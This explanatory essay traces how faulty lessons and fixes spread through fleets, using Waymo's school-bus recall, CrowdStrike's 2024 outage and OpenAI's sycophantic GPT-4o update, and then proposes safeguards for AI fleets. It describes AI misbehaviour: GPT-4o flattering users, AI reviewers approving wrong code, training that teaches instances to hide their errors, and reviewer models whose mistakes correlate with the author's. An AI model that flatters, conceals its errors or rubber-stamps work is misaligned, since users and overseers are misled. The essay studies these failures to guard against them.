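After a Waymo car makes a mistake, the company collects records of what happened, and engineers look for the cause and change the software. Waymo then sends the change to the fleet in an update; the car doesn't change its own driving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes how this worked in the case of school buses.

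On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo detected this by monitoring its cars. In October its engineers investigated why such events had become more common, identified a fault and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it on the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

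Robotaxi developers do much of their validation in simulation. They can take a recorded encounter with a bus, put the new software in control and see whether the simulated car stays stopped. They can rerun the encounter thousands of times with small changes, but they can only simulate situations they have recorded or thought of. If every simulated bus has the same pattern of lights, they won't learn how the car responds to a different pattern.

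Waymo called its validation "successful" without explaining what it involved. NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation, including the measures Waymo used and what it concluded, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

### A fault that came with an earlier update

Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With this change, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

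The rule of getting out of a bus's way works when the bus is trying to pull out, but is dangerous when it is letting children off. According to Waymo, the rule had not caused this behaviour until the new predictions began to trigger it at the wrong time. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled cars had the fault. The company had spread the error to a whole fleet within weeks, while a human driver who misunderstands the law endangers only the children he meets.

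NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about a car in Atlanta. On 22 September, the car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

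### Nineteen violations, then six more

The Atlanta case also led Austin's school district to check its own bus video, which showed Waymo cars passing the buses illegally. On 5 November Waymo assured the district by letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 known violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

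The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", but the five violations are weak evidence for that. All 19 violations had happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo, which had reassured the district too early, was still installing the fix until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may have had the old software.

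The violation on 1 December is much harder to excuse. The bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The next day Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December. The recall required no workshop visits and was a formal notice of a defect that Waymo considered fixed. It listed 12 related citations, none later than 14 November.

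The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). An assistant chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district's police had issued 25 tickets by early March. The table combines these counts with the dates of the update and treats each ticket as one violation.

| Period | Software on Waymo's cars | Violations in Austin |
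|---|---|---|
| 19 August–5 November 2025 | An older release, then the faulty one | 14 |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo was installing the fix | 5 |
| 17 November 2025–early March 2026 | All affected cars had the fix | 6 |

Violations fell from about 1.5 a week before Waymo finished installing the fix to about 0.4 a week afterwards. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 times, even allowing two weeks for the winter holiday. Unless Waymo was driving much less in Austin, the fix probably prevented many violations. It did not prevent all of them, though Waymo had presented it as the remedy.

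### More than one reason to pass a bus

The most likely explanation is that Waymo's engineers found a real fault but not the only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault, but Austin alone had filmed 19 violations by then, so at least seven had a different cause or one Waymo had not established. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That period began three months before the release that Waymo blamed, but we would need the date of each violation to show that the problem was older than the release.

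In December, Waymo brought two cars to a parking lot in Austin and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). It would have needed this data less if the cars' only problem had been their readiness to clear the way. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed the test.

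A test of that size could easily have missed a rare failure. If a car fails in one encounter in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 trial encounters will include no failures.

A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, then sent the company's remote assistance staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

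The November fix would not have helped here because it was meant to stop cars from moving off to clear the way. This car had stopped, and the person who checked gave it the wrong answer. NHTSA had seen that such checks might matter, since it asked in the first item of its December request when remote staff could let a car proceed past a stopped bus.

Waymo's explanation seems to have been true but incomplete, unlike the one NASA accepted for the water in an astronaut's helmet, which was false. An incomplete explanation is harder to notice than a false one because acting on it brings some improvement. The fix may also have failed in some encounters of the kind it was meant for. The video from the buses doesn't establish which happened, or whether both did, because it shows what a car did but not what its software had calculated.

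### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim in January. He said the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

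As with the close calls near Washington, the lack of collisions proves little. Even 25 illegal passes without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about one in nine per pass.

To test the comparison with human drivers, one would need this figure for both groups:

rate of illegal passing = illegal passes / encounters with a stopped school bus

Austin's buses recorded just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. If these are spread evenly over the school year, Waymo's cars accounted for roughly one in 200 of the passes between August and early March. They would have done better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That seems a large share for a company with about 3,000 affected cars nationwide, though a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. Waymo's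 Safety Board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company gave no rates in its report.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's broader claim that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which would be a reduction of about 92%. Such comparisons usually set the robotaxis' crashes per mile against those of people driving in similar places. The result depends on which human miles the researchers choose, since motorways have few pedestrians, and on how they adjust for unreported minor crashes. Crash counts can also vary widely with reporting. The city of Austin recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while The Texas Tribune counted just under two dozen in federal data.

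Waymo also compares its cars with a modelled human driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while in the company's peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The modelled impact speed depends on how fast the human is assumed to be driving at the start. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down, and NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

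If Waymo's overall record is as good as it claims, taking its cars off the road would lead to more crashes, because passengers would travel with human drivers instead. This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal when the district asked it to suspend service for about eight hours each school day. But low crash rates elsewhere don't show that this fault was fixed. Waymo could also have considered a smaller restriction, such as keeping its cars off streets with scheduled bus stops during those hours.

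### What the bus cameras added

Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. Without the cameras, the district might not have discovered the Waymo violations, because its bus drivers had reported none of them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo could show that every car had the new software, just as the FAA could check that airlines had put the 737 MAX directive into their manuals. The cameras recorded whether the cars actually stopped. They worked the same way before and after the update, and Waymo did not control them. Without that record, regulators would have had to rely much more on the company's own account of its fix.

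The district could count violations, but not the encounters in which a Waymo car had waited properly, and it couldn't see why a car had moved. Waymo had the missing information. Combining its records with the district's would have given the violation rate for each version of the software and the cause of each violation.

The district also had little power to make Waymo act. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. Waymo paid every ticket on time. The fine was $300 per ticket, according to Reuters, which would come to $7,500 for all 25. The assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune that the Waymos "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

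### The position in November 2026

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not concluded that the fix failed.

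In Austin, by contrast, 19 of the 25 violations came before the installation was complete. NHTSA is evidently counting a different set of incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency's file lists only eight Austin citations and keeps the total and the number of manufacturer reports confidential. Many of the incidents may therefore come from other cities or from Waymo's own data.

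The fix could also have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because NHTSA had data from nearly a year of later driving. For example, if NHTSA had counted 15 incidents in the three months before the fix and 25 in the year after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from five to about two. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell unless NHTSA publishes the incident dates and the number of bus encounters.

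Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If violations in Austin had continued at 0.4 a week, the district would have recorded about eight more by early November, not counting the summer holiday. So if Waymo's claim is correct and the cameras kept running, one of its later changes probably worked. The claim is weaker evidence in cities where buses have no cameras, because nobody there may be able to issue a citation.

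The NTSB has not yet published its final report on the Austin incidents. Meanwhile, Waymo has had a similar problem on freeways, where its cars drove into active construction zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways in November 2026, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it works on a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Austin's school district had asked for a similar pause around its buses a year earlier, but it had no authority to order one.

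## Which safeguards carry over to AI fleets

Organizations use seven main safeguards to keep wrong lessons from spreading, and an AI developer could adopt a version of each. Some become easier with AI, because a log can record which instance wrote a note and a developer can test a lesson on hundreds of copies at once. Getting a second opinion becomes harder, because the reviewer may be a copy of the author.

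Two recent software failures help show which safeguards hold up in a fleet. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model's responses too agreeable. The table compares both failures with the earlier cases.

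| Safeguard | Failure it guards against | Case that shows it | Form in an AI fleet | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | The author is wrong and nobody notices | Respected Xerox technicians tested repair tips; NASA's specialists all accepted the drink-bag explanation | A test that tries the lesson out, or a reviewer unlike the author | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the author |
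| Recorded origin | Nobody can trace a lesson or judge its support | The Army's VICTOR cites the posts behind an answer | A log linking each note to its session and evidence | A traceable claim can still be false |
| Scope conditions | Instances use a lesson where it doesn't hold | The Naval Research Laboratory's software showed a lesson only when its conditions matched the plan | Conditions that software checks before showing a note | The author doesn't know which circumstances mattered |
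| Protected reporting | Fear of blame hides mistakes | Pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA | Error reports that never lower an instance's reward in training | Nobody acts on the reports, or the instance never noticed the error |
| Staged release | One bad change harms the whole fleet | CrowdStrike's outage | A small group of instances gets the change first | The harm is rare, or the trial doesn't measure it |
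| Expiry and rollback | An outdated or harmful lesson stays in use | NASA kept old database entries indefinitely; OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update | Notes that lapse unless someone rechecks them; an earlier version ready to restore | The damage is already done, or useful lessons disappear too |
| Verification | Everyone has the lesson but behaviour hasn't changed | Cameras on Austin's school buses filmed Waymo's cars after the fix | A measure of results that the fleet doesn't control | Nobody measures the results that matter |

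### CrowdStrike's update had no trial run

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for attacks. The company studies the data those computers send back, works out what new attacks look like, and sends the computers rules for spotting them. The computers running Falcon are therefore a fleet that learns from its own experience, as an AI fleet might.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that needed a particular value in that position. The next time Windows sent a relevant message,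 the program tried to read a 21st input from a list of 20, and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had checked the rule with its Content Validator, which compared rules with the definition. But the definition didn't match what the program that would use the rule supplied, so the check had the same flaw as the rule. The company didn't routinely run each new rule in that program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company trusted the rule because it had run a stress test in March, had confidence in the validator, and had seen earlier rules of the same type work. None of those four earlier rules had used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

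CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it classed the rules as data instead of code and released them without stages. An AI developer could easily do the same by testing new weights for weeks but letting a note in a shared memory store reach every instance within minutes, even though the note can change what the instances do just as much.

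Delaying the July rules by an hour would have done little harm, because they were for gathering data on possible new attack techniques. The case for speed is stronger for rules that spot a new attack, which may be most useful in their first hours. The faulty file was live for only 78 minutes. The crash was so obvious and so easy to trigger that releasing the file to a few dozen machines first would very probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to take them.

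Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those already stuck restarting. About 99% of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Likewise, deleting a bad note doesn't restore files that instances have already deleted because of it.

### OpenAI's trial measured the wrong thing

Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI tested its update on a small group first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of GPT-4o flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes to the training that each looked beneficial on its own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

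Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

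OpenAI's trial measured users' approval, and people often like answers that agree with them, so the fault looked like an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. The training had also rewarded approval, so the trial shared a weakness with the process it was supposed to check, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

OpenAI would release very little if it cancelled a release whenever a tester disliked a model's tone, but it could have designed a test to investigate the doubt. For example, it could have given the old and new versions the same thousand questions from users who state a wrong opinion, and counted how often each version agreed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a launch based on testers' judgments even when the figures look good.

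OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night, which reduced the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, which included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

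### How many tasks a trial needs

A developer can work out in advance which failures a staged release is likely to catch. Let *p*₁ be the failure rate with the old version and *p*₂ the rate with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version has to complete about this many tasks:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

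The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table applies the formula to a test group of 100 instances, each doing 20 tasks a day.

| Rise in failure rate | Tasks per version | Time for the test group |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 5% | about 585 | about 7 hours |
| From 2% to 3% | about 3,800 | about 2 days |
| From 1 to 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 | about 12 days |
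| From 1 to 2 in 100,000 | about 2.35 million | about 1,176 days |

The trial in the last row would take more than three years, and the developer would have replaced the model by then. If the old failure rate were known exactly from past records, the test group would need only about a million tasks, but those would still take about 500 days. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one odd supplier causes fifty failures in an afternoon, they are closer to one piece of evidence than fifty, so the trial needs more tasks.

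A larger test group produces a result sooner but doesn't reduce the number of failures during the test. Half of a 10,000-instance fleet would complete 2.35 million tasks in about 24 days, but those tasks would still include about 47 failures at the new rate, compared with about 24 at the old rate. That many failures may be acceptable if each is a badly formatted invoice, but not if each is a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian.

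Simulation can avoid this problem if the developer knows which situation to test. Suppose the failure happens only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks, and the new version raises the failure rate in that situation from 10% to 20%. Across all tasks, this is the same rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000. But if the developer can simulate the situation, each version needs only 196 trials. Waymo could use this method for school buses once it knew its cars had a problem with them.

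### Reviewers that repeat the author's mistake

Having another instance read a lesson before it spreads takes much less work than a trial. But instances of one model tend to misread evidence in the same way, so a second instance shown the Lyon invoice could easily agree that all invoice dates put the day first.

A different model is a better choice of reviewer, but often not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that as models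 become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of asking many models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The researchers calculated how many independent judges a panel was worth:

effective number of judges = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

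Some of the correlation among the best models may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answers, since good judges would all be marked wrong on the same items. Even so, developers should not count three matching verdicts as three separate checks. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones brought in more independent evidence and raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The three models named above scored higher on their own, at 93.3%, but on a second benchmark the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68%.

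Judging two answers side by side is easier than deciding whether one piece of work is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review code written by AI agents, including their own. Each model saw 1,090 wrong programs and, for each one, a correct program by the same author for the same request. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lenient reviewers accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected at least 41% of the correct ones.

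These were hard cases, because the agents had already tested the incorrect programs and reported them as finished. Reviewers would presumably catch more mistakes in a rough draft. The hard cases are the relevant ones for lessons, because a lesson also reaches a reviewer only after its author has decided it is right.

Reviewers do badly partly because they trust what the author tells them. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI reviewers rarely run the code they review. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the author's description presented it as correct.

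Other studies report better results from review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. One review by Opus and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex benefited from reviewing its own drafts but Claude gained little, perhaps because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing.

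Review can also introduce errors. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an AI system for climate science in which other models review an agent's code. When two reviewers made the same false criticism, the agent gave in and broke correct code.

A signal from outside the models is more reliable. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed hidden tests and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of 20-request projects that ended up fully correct rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models given repeated chances, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The signal doesn't have to be perfect, since wrongly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work lowered the share of fully correct projects by at most two percentage points. So a developer with a limited budget may do better collecting customers' complaints about wrong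 dates than paying for a fifth AI reviewer.

### Trials that only copies allow

AI fleets have a large advantage over human organizations in testing whether a lesson helps. A developer can start two groups of identical instances on the same tasks, give the lesson to only one group, and compare the results. The groups don't differ in talent, experience or enthusiasm, which could skew a comparison between groups of people.

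By the formula above, detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 85% takes about 900 tasks per group. If each task takes an hour, 1,800 instances could finish the trial in an hour. The consulting firm probably didn't have enough competitive bids to test even one sales pitch.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) edited single beliefs in the memories of AI agents. They left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with text files as memory and no assigned goal. One agent recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, then found hours later that it could be placed higher up. The researchers then tested the agents on tasks such as building a tall tower. Deleting the notes on a technique made agents worse at the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved their performance. Researchers can't run this test on people, because they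 can't delete a single belief from a person's memory.

A fleet that tests many lessons will approve some useless ones. If a developer tests 1,000 useless lessons at the 5% level, about 50 will seem to have an effect by chance, and about 25 of those will seem to help. Testing those 25 again on new tasks should leave fewer than one. The tests also need a way to tell success from failure. They need a safe copy of the workplace too, because nobody can take back an email that an instance has sent to a real customer.

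### Lessons that lose their conditions

AI agents often drop the scope condition when they write a lesson. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the lessons agents drew from failed tasks. Depending on the model and the task, about 20% to 35% of the updates had lost a condition or were stated with more certainty than the evidence allowed. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page".

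The researchers then kept only lessons they had checked by hand. The agents did slightly better on the tasks that had produced the lessons, but in four of five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons fitted only the original task. The test was harsh because the agents learned only from failures and nobody told them what had gone wrong. Agents that learned from successes improved more on new tasks. Even so, the result suggests that a validator should try a lesson on tasks unlike the one it came from, as the lift engineer did when he went inland.

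A record of where a lesson came from can help recover a lost condition, but only if it leads back to the original evidence. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted wrong values in a model's memory, and 80% of them were still there at the end of the conversation. Nearly all the resulting wrong answers quoted the altered record. When the researchers told the model an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its own reasoning, because the record seemed to support the answer. In the invoice case, a link to the delivery slip would be more useful than a link to the note that summarized it.

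A lesson's origins also matter when someone removes it. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a wrong rule leaves behind any later rules that agents drew from work done under it. A developer who has recorded which notes each session read can find those later rules and check them too. Dreaming would have to keep these links when it rewrites a store, or developers could not trace rules back past the rewrite.

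Deleting a wrong record may not be enough either. In tests described in *StateWise* (2026), deletion reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. Replacing the record with checked evidence worked better. Expiry dates have the same drawback. When a note about a supplier's date format expires, the next instance has to guess the format again, so it makes more sense for the expiry date to trigger a check than a deletion.

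### Training that discourages reports

AI instances may need an equivalent of the protection that pilots get when they report to NASA. An instance has no licence to lose, but training can discourage it from admitting errors, much as blame discourages people. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning makes a model's highly rated responses more likely. If raters give a lower score to "I finished, but I may have entered three dates wrongly" than to "I finished", training will make the admission less likely, even if nobody intended that.

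A developer could offer similar protection by collecting instances' error reports separately and keeping them out of the scores used in training. The developer would lose some useful training data and would have to resist using the reports later when it wanted to reduce errors quickly.

A developer can also measure the share of mistakes that go unreported, which aviation can't. It could plant 200 errors in a set of tasks and count how many the instances mention. If the count falls from 60 before a round of training to 30 after it, the training may have taught the instances to keep quiet, or it may have made them worse at noticing errors. To tell which, the developer could ask other copies directly whether the same work contains an error. If they find as many errors as copies did when asked before the training, the first explanation is more likely.

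### Does perfect copying remove the problem?

The main difficulty with lessons-learned systems was getting busy people to write lessons down, find them and follow them. Hinton and Patel expect AI copies to share what they learn almost without loss. If they do, the history of these systems may seem to be of little use to AI developers.

Sharing speeds up learning. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents shared records of their successes and the rules they had drawn from them. They reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, and the researchers estimated that a lone agent would need about 500 questions to do as well. The total experience was therefore about the same, but the sharing agents gathered it in parallel.

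Copying solves the delivery problem that made NASA's database fail, but many of the other failures happened after the information had arrived. CrowdStrike's rule, for example, reached millions of computers in 78 minutes, and they applied it exactly. Waymo installed its school-bus fix on every affected car, and the 737 MAX directive covered every airline that flew the aircraft.

Fast copying makes checking more important. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 instances does 200,000 tasks a day, and a new lesson will save one minute per task if it is right and waste 20 minutes per task if it is wrong. Delaying a good lesson for a day of testing forgoes a saving of about 3,300 hours of the instances' time, while following a bad one for a day wastes about 67,000 hours. A day's test that reliably catches bad lessons is therefore worthwhile unless the developer is more than 95% sure that the lesson is right.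 The same threshold would apply to a single instance, but a day of following a bad lesson would waste less than seven hours, which would hardly justify a test.

Patel could reply that a central model with access to all the fleet's experience would be very good at testing lessons. He is probably right about common tasks with clear results, since 200,000 tasks a day will quickly expose a procedure that does nothing. The central model would have much more trouble with rare accidents and with harms that nobody measures, such as flattery. It would also be reviewing conclusions drawn by its own copies. In March's simulation, the organization could correct an official belief only while some members still disagreed with it, and perfect copying removes that disagreement before the belief can be corrected.

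A developer can, however, copy the raw records to every instance at once, including records of failures, and stage the release of the conclusions drawn from them.
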